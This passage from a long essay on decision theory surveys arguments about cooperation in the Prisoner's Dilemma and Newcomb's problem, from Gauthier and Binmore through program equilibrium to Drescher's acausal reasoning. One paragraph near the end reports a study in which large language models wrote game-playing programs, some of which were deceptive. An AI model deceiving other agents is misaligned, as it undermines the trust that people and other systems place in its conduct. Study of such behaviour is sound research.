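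CLINT no longer dominates. Both players being CLINTs is an equilibrium, and so is both being JOHNs. CLINT is the better choice for Alice if the probability that Bob is a CLINT is more than one-third. Gauthier's formula gives the same threshold with these probabilities, because Binmore's payoffs are those of Gauthier's example multiplied by three.

Solving the larger game in the orthodox way therefore gives Gauthier's own condition for when constraint benefits an agent. The objection "you have changed the game" mostly restates his point about *dispositions*, but it is a much better criticism of what he said about *acts*. Binmore's CLINTs have no decision left to make after they recognize each other, because they have already committed themselves. Gauthier wanted an agent who could still defect at that stage and rationally didn't. In orthodox theory, an agent who can still defect will do so,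 and everyone can predict this. Gauthier would have to rely on his claim that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition or the best way of deliberating, which Binmore's model neither uses nor refutes.

A larger game doesn't always make cooperation possible either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in an entry revised in October 2025, that adding conditional strategies can create another dilemma, in which defection no longer dominates but mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. Nigel Howard's first-level metagame is an example.

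### Newcomb's problem as a contradiction

Binmore is just as impatient with Newcomb's problem. In his version, one box holds $1, and the other holds $2 if Bob has predicted that Alice will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. He thinks no game can fit this story, because Alice must have a real choice and make it only after Bob has acted, yet Bob must already know what it will be. If Bob sees Alice's choice before deciding whether to fill the second box, she should take only that box, and taking both doesn't dominate. If he decides before she chooses, taking both dominates, but he can't know what she will do. Binmore says Nozick relied on contradictory assumptions by switching between these two games, and that anything follows from a contradiction.

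But Nozick only required the predictor to be very reliable, not to know the choice. A predictor who knows enough about a person can reliably predict a choice that person hasn't made yet. Binmore concedes that a fallible predictor makes the story consistent, but says that no change to the numbers could make it optimal to play a dominated strategy. With the amounts of money he uses, EDT recommends taking one box if Bob is right more than 75% of the time, and CDT recommends taking both. Binmore is therefore siding with CDT in the old dispute here, rather than showing that the problem contains a contradiction.

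### Cooperation without commitment

If rational agents can't commit themselves, the orthodox theorist has to explain how they manage to trade. In 1988 Binmore discussed two criminals who exchange heroin for money, when either can walk off at any time. Like Schelling's donors to the Red Cross, they can proceed in small steps. In Binmore's model, the buyer has $100, the seller has 100 units of heroin, and they take turns handing over a dollar or a unit. Each dollar or unit is worth one cent to the giver and a dollar to the receiver, so a complete exchange leaves each with what he values at $100, compared with $1 if they don't trade at all.

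Backward induction implies that they won't trade at all, because whoever moves last gains a cent by keeping the last item. Binmore avoided this result by assuming that real people don't care about a cent and will settle for anything close enough to the best available payoff. Completing the deal is then an equilibrium, but he admitted that cheating is one too, and that game theory had not yet adequately solved such puzzles.

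This is a reasonable account of how people trade, but it exposes the orthodox theory of rationality to a complaint like McClennen's, because perfectly rational criminals would end up with $1 each and slightly careless ones with $100 each.

Experiments give the orthodox side better support. Somewhat more than half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a laboratory Prisoner's Dilemma, but after about ten trials with changing partners only around 10% still do. Binmore attributes the early cooperation to habit. He argues that people follow a social norm from the repeated games of daily life, and drop it as they learn that nobody can punish them in the laboratory. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger had the Orma of East Africa play a game about contributing to a common fund, her research assistants at once called it the "harambee" game, after the local custom of collecting money for projects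 such as schools. Her subjects gave generously, although the game, unlike the custom, had no penalty for giving nothing.

These results count against the idea that ordinary people cooperate in one-shot games because they reason as Hofstadter did. They provide little evidence about players who can read each other, since experimenters usually keep subjects anonymous.

### Is it the right game for Gauthier?

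In *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), Steven Kuhn asks whether the game suits the purpose Gauthier used it for. Gauthier made it central to his moral theory because each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as he loses by cooperating himself, a property described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. This makes the game a natural model of morality as a bargain in which everyone accepts a constraint in return for a larger benefit.

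Not every Prisoner's Dilemma has this property. The average of the highest and lowest payoffs must be at least the payoff for mutual defection and at most the payoff for mutual cooperation. The payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 meet this condition, because the average is 2.5. But suppose mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection pays 3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the victim gets 0. Defection still dominates and both players still prefer mutual cooperation, but the average of 2.5 is now below 3. A defector gains only 2 if the other player switches to cooperating, while a player who cooperates with a defector loses 3, so the benefits of the moral rule are too small to justify the possible loss.

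Simple exchanges always pass this test. Bill has a blue cap, Rose has a red one, and each wants the other's. Each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at k, where k is more than 1. If they trade, each gets k, and if they both keep their caps, each gets 1. If one person ends up with both caps, that person gets k + 1 and the other gets 0. The average of k + 1 and 0 is exactly halfway between the payoffs for trading and for keeping. Gauthier can therefore keep his model for promises and trades, but he can't assume that every Prisoner's Dilemma is a moral problem of the kind he had in mind.

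### Models that let the reasoning back in

Some later theorists accepted the demand for an explicit model and changed one assumption of the orthodox theory. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass did this for Gauthier's idea in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). The usual theory treats players as opaque, so Bob's move would stay the same if Alice changed hers. Halpern and Pass let Alice believe that if she switched to hawk, Bob might notice and switch too. She then compares the 2 she gets if both play dove as planned with the 1 she gets if she switches and Bob notices, and she plays dove.

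They also worked out which strategies are compatible with players being rational and believing that the others would still be rational if they themselves switched. They remove any strategy whose best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative, and repeat this until no more strategies can be removed. In Binmore's game, dove survives because its best possible payoff is 2 and hawk's worst is 1. Hawk also survives, so their theory allows rational players to cooperate but doesn't require it.

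Valerio Capraro and Halpern gave a more exact condition in *Translucent Players* (2014). Suppose Alice thinks Bob means to play dove with probability β, and would detect a switch to hawk and play hawk in response with probability α. In Binmore's game, dove is worth 2β to her. If she switches, Bob plays dove with probability β(1 − α), so hawk is worth 1 + 2β(1 − α). Dove is better if αβ is above 1/2. More generally, if cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, αβ must be above c/b. Cooperation should therefore become more common as the benefit grows relative to the cost, which is what experimenters find. The condition could also fit Binmore's evidence that cooperation declines, if players who meet defectors lower their estimate of β. With α at 0.8, Alice stops cooperating once β falls below 0.625.

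These models add the assumption that Alice's change of mind leaks to Bob before he moves. The leak is a causal influence, so a follower of CDT who believed in it would also play dove. An orthodox critic could represent it as an extra stage at which Bob receives a signal, and ask why he responds as Alice expects. Neither model applies to Hofstadter's players, whose answers are already in sealed envelopes.

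The economist John Roemer came closer to Hofstadter with what he called *Kantian equilibrium*, in a 2010 paper of that name and the book *How We Cooperate* (2019). He leaves the payoffs alone and changes how players choose. In the simplest version, each player takes the action they would most like everyone to take, rather than the best reply to the others. In a symmetric game this is Hofstadter's recommendation, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 it means cooperating.

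Roemer also covered players in different positions, which Hofstadter's columns had not. In the equilibrium of his *multiplicative* version, nobody would want everyone's effort to be multiplied by the same factor. Suppose two people fish the same lake for x and y hours, and the first earns x(12 − x − y) and the second y(12 − x − y). In the Nash equilibrium, each fishes for 4 hours and earns 16. If each fishes for 3 hours, they earn 18 each, and neither would want both of them to increase or reduce their hours in the same proportion. Either could earn 20.25 by fishing for 4.5 hours while the other stayed at 3, but a Kantian considers only proportional changes that everyone makes. The rule doesn't ensure fair shares in this example, since any division of 6 total hours satisfies it. One person could fish for 5 hours and earn 30 while the other fished for 1 and earned 6.

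Roemer's players need to trust that the others will ask the Kantian question, and they need a reason to ask it themselves. Roemer offers his equilibrium mainly to explain how people cooperate, and for that purpose it may be enough that some of them think this way. Binmore complained that Kant never gave a reason to accept his principle as a requirement of rationality. A selfish player who trusts the others to fish for 3 hours can still ask why she shouldn't fish for 4.5.

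## From detectable dispositions to program equilibrium, 1992 to the present

Binmore complained that Gauthier never explained what holds people to a disposition or how others can detect it. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson answered both objections in *Artificial Morality* (1992) by making his players computer programs. A program's strategy can't change after its opponent has read it, and the opponent can find out what the program will do by running it. Danielson sided with Gauthier and McClennen, but he wanted to test moral principles by experiment as well as by argument.

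### Danielson's two kinds of cooperator

Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that Danielson wasn't satisfied with strategies like tit-for-tat, which cooperate in repeated games because doing so benefits them later. Danielson saw that as mere selfishness. He therefore used a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player knows the other's strategy, and wrote the strategies in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

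The *conditional cooperator*, Danielson's version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. But against a player who cooperates whatever anyone else does, it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. To avoid this loss, Danielson's *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. It exploits unconditional cooperators because they don't meet the second condition.

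With the usual payoffs, the program named at the left of each row scores as follows:

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

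The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator in every column. *No Place to Hide* (1996), a critical article on Danielson, sums up his view as the claim that nice guys finish first, though not necessarily the nicest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as advice to a player. If a player only forms a visible intention to cooperate, it is unclear why anyone should expect her to carry it out when ignoring it would give her a higher payoff. A designer who picks a program avoids this problem, because the program will run as written. But for the same reason, Danielson's programs don't resolve Binmore's objection. Like the CLINTs in the Film Star Game, they have no choice left once the game begins.

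### How the programs avoid checking each other forever

If a conditional cooperator runs its opponent's program to see what it will do, and the opponent does the same, neither will ever move. This is the computer version of Holly Smith's objection that two constrained maximizers may each wait for the other. Danielson wrote approximations of both his cooperators that cooperate with their own copies. According to the encyclopedia, they still can't play against every possible program.

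Philipps thought the difficulty was worse for reciprocal cooperators. If two conditional cooperators meet, either can safely go first, since the other will respond in kind. But a reciprocal cooperator that cooperated first would look like an unconditional cooperator, which the other would exploit. Philipps suggested that two players should cooperate by default if they follow the same rule and it doesn't settle what they should do. He credited Danielson with a narrower version of this default.

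A program can apply the default by comparing its opponent's text with its own before running it. If the texts match, it cooperates without entering the loop. J. V. Howard's MIRROR does only this. The default doesn't cover a conditional cooperator that meets a reciprocal cooperator, because their rules differ, but Danielson's versions of the two still cooperate with each other.

### A moral monster?

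Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered that, in a population, Gauthier's conditional cooperators indirectly help defectors survive by supporting the unconditional cooperators whom defectors exploit.

Suppose 40% of a population always cooperate, 30% always defect and 30% are conditional cooperators, and they meet at random. The defectors get an average payoff of 2.6, the conditional cooperators 2.4 and the unconditional cooperators 2.1. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 3.2, while the defectors still get 2.6 and the unconditional cooperators only 1.2. If successful types spread, the unconditional cooperators will dwindle, and the defectors will have fewer victims.

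Philipps illustrates the argument with Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. Applied to people, this policy would mean getting rid of the careless to deprive swindlers of an income. Philipps concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed. Because Danielson had set out to justify morality, he can't easily dismiss the complaint that his winner is immoral by replying that he was only asking which agents succeed.

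Philipps also doubted that the reciprocal cooperator was more rational. He compared it to a merchant who charges a fair price only to customers who haggle. Haggling takes time, and American department stores prospered partly because customers could trust the marked price. The payoff table leaves out effects like these, so the objection doesn't show that Danielson was wrong about the game itself.

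Another of Philipps's suggestions, that some programs might defect against reciprocal cooperators because of how they treat others, does apply within the game. A reciprocal cooperator gains 2 whenever it exploits an unconditional cooperator and loses 2 whenever it meets one of these punishers, because it gets 1 instead of 3. It therefore does better than a conditional cooperator only if unconditional cooperators outnumber punishers. But the punisher also loses 2 each time, so it isn't obvious why any program would punish.

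### Tennenholtz's program equilibrium

Danielson's results depend on which programs happen to be in the population, and according to the encyclopedia, what counts as success is somewhat vague. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined an equilibrium instead of running a tournament. Each player submits a program, a computer runs them all, and each program selects a move, possibly at random. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs, meaning that no player can raise their expected payoff by submitting a different program.

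Tennenholtz was thinking of software that acts for people on the internet, such as agents that bid in eBay auctions. He built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses both roles. It reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two programs are the same, and defects otherwise.

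As with MIRROR, a player who submits anything else gets at most 1 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of the one-shot game. Tennenholtz didn't need Howard's method of storing the instructions twice, because his programming language has a built-in name for the program's own text. The language also has no loops, so every program finishes.

Tennenholtz then proved a far more general theorem, which covers any number of players. A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when the player responds as well as possible. He showed that any combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if it gives every player at least their minimax value and the players can reach it by choosing their moves or randomizing independently between them.

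To prove it, Tennenholtz has all the players submit one long text, which does the following:

1. It stores the move, or the random mixture of moves, that each player is supposed to make.
2. It also stores, for each player, what the others should do to hold that player to the minimax value.
3. It compares its own text with everyone else's. If somebody's differs, it carries out the punishment for that player.
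4. If all the texts match, it looks up which player it is acting for and makes that player's move.

A player who submits anything else gets no more than the minimax value, so has no reason to switch. Similar results, called folk theorems, already existed for repeated games, in which players punish a defection in later rounds. Here the punishment comes in the same round, because the programs detect the defector before they move.

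### An unequal equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, Column hurts Row most by defecting. Row's best response is to defect too, which yields 1, so each player's minimax value is 1.

Suppose the text tells Row to cooperate always and Column to cooperate half the time. If the texts match, the expected payoffs are

- Row: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5;
- Column: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.

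Both payoffs are greater than 1, so this is also a program equilibrium. If Row submitted any other program, Column's program would defect and Row would get 1 at most. Column could demand even more. If Column cooperates only a third of the time, Row gets exactly 1 and Column gets about 4.33. If Column cooperated any less often, Row would do better to defect.

The theorem therefore shows that rational programmers *can* cooperate, but not that they will, or on what terms. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. If Row submits a text that favours Row and Column submits one that favours Column, the texts won't match and both will get 1. Schelling's bargainers ran the same risk when their letters crossed in the post. Gauthier's principle for dividing the gains from cooperation would have given each player 3, but the definition of program equilibrium includes no such principle.

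With these payoffs, requiring players to randomize independently excludes nothing, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that in games of this shape they can still reach every possible average of the four outcomes. But if a lone defector got 10 instead of 5, players who randomized independently with the same probabilities could get at most about 3.67 each. They could get an average of 5 each by tossing one coin to decide who defects. Tennenholtz acknowledged that his theorem didn't cover this kind of joint randomizing and left it for later work.

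### Which Howard?

Tennenholtz described program equilibrium as a rigorous way to implement conditional moves, "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson". A footnote cites the section on transparency in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma. J. V. Howard's MIRROR is nearly the same program as Tennenholtz's, so readers might naturally assume that Tennenholtz meant him.

The entry as it stood at the time points instead to Nigel Howard, the only Howard in that section in both the October 2001 and August 2003 versions. It describes him as probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically. It adds that the cooperative rule in his metagames amounts to Danielson's reciprocal cooperation, which explains why Tennenholtz would name Howard and Danielson together. Only a later version recommends J. V. Howard's "earlier enlightening discussion" of Danielson's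 approach.

Tennenholtz almost certainly meant Nigel Howard, and he seems not to have known that J. V. Howard had published a self-recognizing program in 1988, or that McAfee had proved the result in 1984. He did add something that neither of them is known for, a text that can give each player a different part, whereas MIRROR treats both players alike. This addition makes the general theorem possible.

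### When the texts don't match

Like MIRROR, Tennenholtz's program defects if the other program's text differs from its own by even one extra space, so the programmers have to agree on a text beforehand. They don't need to trust each other to submit it, since a player who breaks the agreement only triggers the punishment. But if two strangers both want to cooperate and write their programs separately, they will almost certainly fail.

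In a paper also called *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge looked for a test that depends on what a program does. Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether two programs always behave alike, so their test checks only whether the opponent's program will cooperate with the player's own. It relies on *model checking*, which engineers use to verify that a system with finitely many states will behave as intended.

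They represented each strategy as a tree. At every branch, a condition about what the players have done or will do determines which way the program goes. A player can then submit the strategy "I'll cooperate if he will". Two players can submit this strategy in different words and still cooperate.

Each player's conditions can refer to the other's future moves, so the conditions may be circular. If one player copies the other and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both conditions. If both copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the conditions, which is Holly Smith's problem again. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of strategies has any consistent outcome is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is not an obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma but may be in large games.

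*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, uses *commitment devices* instead of programs. Each player chooses a device that fixes how they will respond to each device the other might choose, as when a shop promises to match a competitor's prices. Because the players choose from a menu set in advance, they don't have to compare program texts, and there is no endless checking. Players may also play the original game without a commitment.

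They proved that for any two-player game, one such menu is enough to reach every feasible payoff that gives both players at least their minimax value, including the mixtures that Tennenholtz had left out. In the game where a lone defector gets 10, each player could pick "heads" or "tails" at random. If the picks match, Row defects and Column cooperates. If they differ, Row cooperates and Column defects. Neither player can change the odds as long as the other picks at random, so each expects 5. This solution requires somebody to supply the menu and both players to recognize it.

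### Simulation that stops at random

In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld returned to programs that run each other and found a simple way to keep them from running forever. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same.

When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. But at every level there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without simulating any further, so the chain ends after an average of 20 programs. The last one cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate, even if one programmer added extra spaces or used 10% instead of 5%.

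The 5% costs little against an unconditional defector. Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 instead of 1, and the defector averages 1.2. A player who submits a program that cooperates with probability q against it can expect

1.2 + 2.75q − 0.95q².

This increases throughout from q = 0 to q = 1, where it is 3, so the best reply is to always cooperate. With the usual payoffs, the same holds for any stopping probability up to one third. Unlike Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, the program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, because it copies whatever its opponent does.

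With three players, the method can break down. Each program simulates two others, each of which simulates two more. With a 5% chance of stopping, each program starts an average of 1.9 new simulations, so the process may never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that all simulations at a given level stop together. Their programs can then reach the full range of payoffs in a folk theorem. They also proved that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's matching texts can. Another remedy, from 2014, uses programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will.

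In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had large language models, rather than people, write programs for games in which the players can read each other's code. They tested how well the models could predict what a program would do, and watched how the programs changed over repeated games. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Tennenholtz's programs can't be deceived, because they only check whether two texts are identical, but a model that has to interpret its opponent's code can misjudge it. Such models are like Gauthier's translucent agents, who benefit from cooperating only if they read each other well enough.

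## Drescher's Good and Real and acting for what one cannot cause, 1991 to 2009

Hofstadter's players cannot influence each other, unlike programs that read each other before they move. The philosopher John Leslie and the computer scientist Gary Drescher each argued that the players can still cooperate, because it can make sense to act for the sake of something one's act does not cause.

### Leslie's double

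In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like a gigantic mirror. He puts out a hand and feels flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and he has met his double, who does whatever he does with left and right reversed. If Leslie kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies on the other side.

Leslie can *ensure* the second death without causing it. His double's hand throws the second stone, but if Leslie were to throw a stone, his double would too. Leslie meant more than that his throw would be good evidence of his double's. He called the relation *quasi-causing* and thought it just as good as causing for getting things done. Unlike causing, it is reciprocal, since the double also quasi-causes Leslie to throw.

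Quasi-causing can also run backwards in time. In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, a Professor Laplace has predicted Leslie's choice correctly twenty thousand times, even though Leslie often chose as randomly as he could. The professor might be using a computer model of Leslie that runs faster than Leslie does. If Leslie took the thousand dollars, he would quasi-cause the model to have taken a model thousand earlier, and the professor would have seen this and *caused* the opaque box to be empty. So Leslie leaves the thousand alone. He took the idea of replicas from Lewis, who he thought had not accepted how strong his own points were.

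Leslie then faces a computer replica in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If neither confesses, he gains a million minutes of freedom, and if both do, he gains a thousand. If he alone confesses, he gains 1,001,000, and if only the replica does, he gains none. When the replica matches him 92% of the time, staying silent gains him 920,000 minutes on average and confessing gains him 81,000. Even at 51%, staying silent gains him more, with an average of 510,000 minutes compared with 491,000.

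Confessing still dominates, and Leslie responded by imagining that an actor replaces the computer and tries to press whichever button Leslie presses. Leslie's act now causes the actor's, though the actor sometimes slips. A table of the four outcomes would still show confessing ahead by a thousand minutes whatever the actor does, yet it would be foolish to confess for that reason. Leslie concluded that the dominance argument wrongly treats connected choices as disconnected. A two-boxer can agree about the actor but reply that only a *causal* connection counts, so the example helps Leslie's case only if quasi-causing is as good as causing.

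Leslie also held that a replica that errs 8% of the time because of voltage faults gives him the same reasons as one that errs 8% of the time because it is crude. This seems wrong for some crude replicas. Suppose a crude replica checks only for a gene that inclines people to confess, and is right about 92% of people. If Leslie talks himself out of confessing, its prediction will not change, because it includes none of his reasoning, whereas a full replica with voltage faults will usually reach the same decision he does. A prediction's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the agent can ensure anything by choosing, and Drescher's theory faces the same difficulty.

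### The choice machine

Drescher came to philosophy from artificial intelligence. In his book *Good and Real* (2006), he tried to show that consciousness, choice and ethics have a place in a mechanical universe. In a 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, Tom Clark writes that the book defends a fully deterministic interpretation of quantum mechanics and the view that past, present and future are equally real. In the last third of the book, Drescher asks why anyone should bother to choose if the future already exists.

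Drescher restated his answer in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference organized by MIRI under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. He described a virtual world whose program leaves nothing to chance. An agent in it has some tasty fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It chooses as follows:

1. It considers the actions it might take.
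2. It works out what would be the case if it took each one.
3. It compares the results according to its preferences.
4. It takes the action with the best result.

The program determined from the start that the agent would go right. But the agent goes right because it worked out that it would fall if it went left. A fatalist agent that saw no point in choosing would do worse. Drescher calls agents like the first one *choice machines*. He thinks that people are choice machines too, and that choice is a kind of computation. In a passage of the book that Clark quotes, he says that a predetermined outcome doesn't prove that an agent made no choice, just as it doesn't prove that a motor exerted no force.

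A commenter on the talk's transcript thought Drescher went too far in calling such acts inalterable. In a deterministic universe, a different act is incompatible with the same laws and the same past, but that doesn't make the act impossible in itself. The commenter added that Drescher's main argument still holds after this correction, because the choice machine only needs to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

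### Raising a hand for the sake of the past

Drescher's more surprising conclusions come from the second step. He uses a *subjunctive means-end relation*, under which an act is a means to a goal if doing the act would mean that the goal holds, whether or not the act causes the goal to hold. Going right is a means to the fruit in this sense, and it also causes the agent to get the fruit. Drescher argued that in other cases the relation holds without causation.

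Drescher's simplest case has no predictor. Let P be true of the state of the universe a billion years ago if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that his right hand is raised now. If he would like P to have been true, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change or influence the past, but he cannot reasonably raise his hand and expect P to have been false. He concluded that he has exactly as much choice about P as about raising his hand.

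A small bet makes the case harder for CDT. Suppose he wins $10 if P was true, and raising his hand costs him a cent. Let p be his probability that P was true. With P as the state of the world, the CDT formula gives 10p − 0.01 for raising his hand and 10p for keeping it down. He therefore keeps his hand down, which saves the cent but guarantees that he loses the bet. A defender of CDT could answer that the formula should leave out combinations the agent knows to be impossible, such as a lowered hand when P was true. But the defender would then have to explain why, in Newcomb's problem, the formula should still include cases where a perfect predictor is wrong.

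In a deterministic universe, the earlier state settled where the hand would be, so P is not just a roundabout description of the hand. This differs from a case Leslie noted, where ordinary English lets us say that in 1939 it was a fact that an atom would decay in 1940, even if nothing had yet settled the matter. Nobody would normally care about P, but in Newcomb's problem a similar fact about the past determines whether a box contains a million dollars.

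### Useful links and mere correlations

EDT also recommends raising the hand, and Drescher said at the end of his talk that the book's account could be seen as "a modified evidentialist theory". The modified theory has to count the link between the hand and P as a reason for acting, but not links like the one in Nozick's example, where choosing an academic career is evidence of a fatal gene.

Clark reports that Drescher led up to Newcomb's problem with the example of crossing a street safely. A careful pedestrian crosses only when the road is clear, so her crossings are nearly always safe. If she concluded from this that crossing makes her safe, she might step out in front of a lorry. Her crossings are safe only because she looks first, so her record is no evidence that crossing clears the road.

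EDT gets this case right because it uses probabilities given everything the pedestrian knows, including that a lorry is coming. Once she has seen the lorry, crossing is no longer evidence of safety. More generally, EDT discards a misleading correlation when the agent's other information already accounts for it.

Drescher's examples call for a different test because, in each of them, the thing the agent acts for depends on how she chooses. A predictor that simulates her goes through the same reasoning, so if she reached a different conclusion, the simulation would have reached it too. By contrast, the lorry driver did not base his route on what she would do when she saw him, and the gene in Nozick's example does not depend on the son's reasoning about his career.

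This test fits the examples, but Drescher had no formal theory behind it. In the talk he mentioned two existing accounts of counterfactuals (what would be true if something else were true), by Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and said they were not necessarily the right ones for making choices. Roughly, both hold fixed whatever the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem this includes the contents of the box, so both accounts favour two-boxing.

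### A million dollars in plain sight

Drescher's predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and her surroundings and simulates them faster than real time. If she were to take only the opaque box, the earlier state of the world would have been one that leads to that choice, and the simulation would have shown it. One-boxing is therefore a means to the million. Some two-boxers object that the set-up merely punishes rationality, like an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher replied that the agent, unlike the student, knows about the rigging before she chooses and can take it into account.

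The opaque lid also means that the predictor doesn't have to foresee the result of its own prediction. If the agent could see what the predictor had done, a contrary agent could take both boxes when she saw a million and only one when she saw none, making any prediction wrong. The machine M that defeats every would-be perfect predictor works the same way.

In a second version, both boxes are transparent. Drescher avoids this difficulty by having the predictor simulate a single case, in which the agent sees a million dollars in the large box. The predictor puts the money there only if she would then take that box alone, so the contrary agent finds it empty.

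Drescher said you should leave the thousand even when you can see the million in the large box. If you were to take both boxes, the large one would not have contained a million, "even though in fact it does" and this can't change. You are therefore acting for the sake of something you already know you have. He admitted that this was too shockingly counterintuitive to defend in a short talk, but he pointed out that only people who accept his view find the million in the box and get it.

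Here Drescher disagrees with EDT as well as CDT. With a perfect predictor, nobody ever sees the million and takes both boxes, so EDT has no probability to use for that case. If the predictor instead errs once in a thousand times, an EDT agent who sees the million is certain it is there, so she takes both boxes to get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. People who would do this average $2,000, because the predictor nearly always leaves their large box empty. Those who would take only the large box when it is full, and both when it is empty, average about $999,000.

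Seeing the lorry breaks the link between crossing and safety, but Drescher thinks that seeing the million does not break the link between one-boxing and the million, because the predictor based its decision on what the agent would do *after* seeing it. An agent who treated the two cases alike would either cross in front of the lorry or lose the million.

Parfit's hitchhiker is in much the same position once he is home. Gauthier would tell him to pay because paying expresses a useful disposition, and McClennen because it completes a plan. Drescher defends the act itself, on the grounds that if the man were not going to pay, he would still be in the desert. This avoids Lewis's objection that a good disposition can lead to a bad act. But the man can see that he is home, and a critic will say that he gets nothing for his money, whatever would otherwise have happened.

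Drescher later explained on LessWrong that the book goes further, with a version that has two simulations and a random event. In it, the agent finds the large box empty and should still give up the thousand, for the sake of a larger reward she would have received if the random event had turned out differently. Drescher argued that she should use the probabilities from before the event, although she now knows its result. Unlike an agent who gives up the thousand in the transparent case and has a million, she leaves with nothing, so her reason for giving it up has to come entirely from an outcome that did not occur.

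### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to ethics

In Drescher's Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Both players are competent enough to find the right answer, and each knows this about the other. The case needs neither determinism nor a predictor. Drescher reasons that if he, as a correct solver, were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so his opponent would cooperate too. His cooperation is a means to his opponent's, although neither player can influence the other.

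In the talk, Drescher credited Hofstadter with the term "superrationality". He did not mention Gauthier or McClennen, and said only that "many authors" had seen a likeness between such reasoning and the Golden Rule or Kant's categorical imperative. He added the subjunctive relation to Hofstadter's argument, which is meant to explain why a player may choose an answer partly because she would like the other player to reach it too. Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic had left this unexplained.

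But it does not remove Binmore's objection that a rational opponent would not copy a mistake. Drescher keeps a player's competence fixed while varying her choice, whereas Binmore keeps the correct answer fixed. Drescher's payoffs also make cooperation unusually easy to defend. With them, a follower of EDT would cooperate with anyone more than about 50.5% likely to match her, compared with 71% for the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.

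Drescher acknowledged that two people in real life are seldom in exactly the same position. He therefore let the person who benefits from your cooperation be someone other than the person whose cooperation benefits you. Suppose you find a stranger's wallet. Returning it would cost you $20 worth of trouble, and getting your own lost wallet back would be worth $100 to you. If people who find wallets reason alike, your decision about the stranger's wallet is symmetric to someone else's decision about yours. Returning it is worthwhile if doing so is correlated with an increase of at least 20 percentage points in the chance that you get yours back.

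Drescher thought the argument could hold even if your benefactor never learns what you did, and even if you have *already* got your wallet back. In the second case, you are like the agent who sees the million. A follower of EDT would keep the stranger's wallet because she already has her own, whereas Drescher would return it. In the book he calls this kind of reason *acausal self-interest*, and contrasts the question "What's in it for me?" with "How would I like it if others treated me that way?"

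The act causes a net loss to the person who does it, but the reason for it still comes from that person's own goals. Clark describes the result as an ethics based on enlightened self-interest, involving only physical agents pursuing their goals. Drescher hoped it might also help people decide what values to expect from an AI, or to give it.

The argument still depends on how closely ordinary people's choices match. Drescher hoped that a weaker "would be-if" relation among imperfectly rational people would be enough, but said he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of the question. The argument also does not obviously protect those whose position we could never occupy. For example, it is hard to find a decision about how to treat a farmer that is symmetric to the farmer's decision about how to treat a hen.

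### Critics and silence

Daniel Dennett, one of the six cooperators in Hofstadter's experiment, called the book "breathtakingly original" on its jacket. Clark, a sympathetic reviewer who shares Drescher's naturalism, wrote that the case for acting for the sake of what already holds was not yet intuitive to him after one reading, and he expected to need several more.

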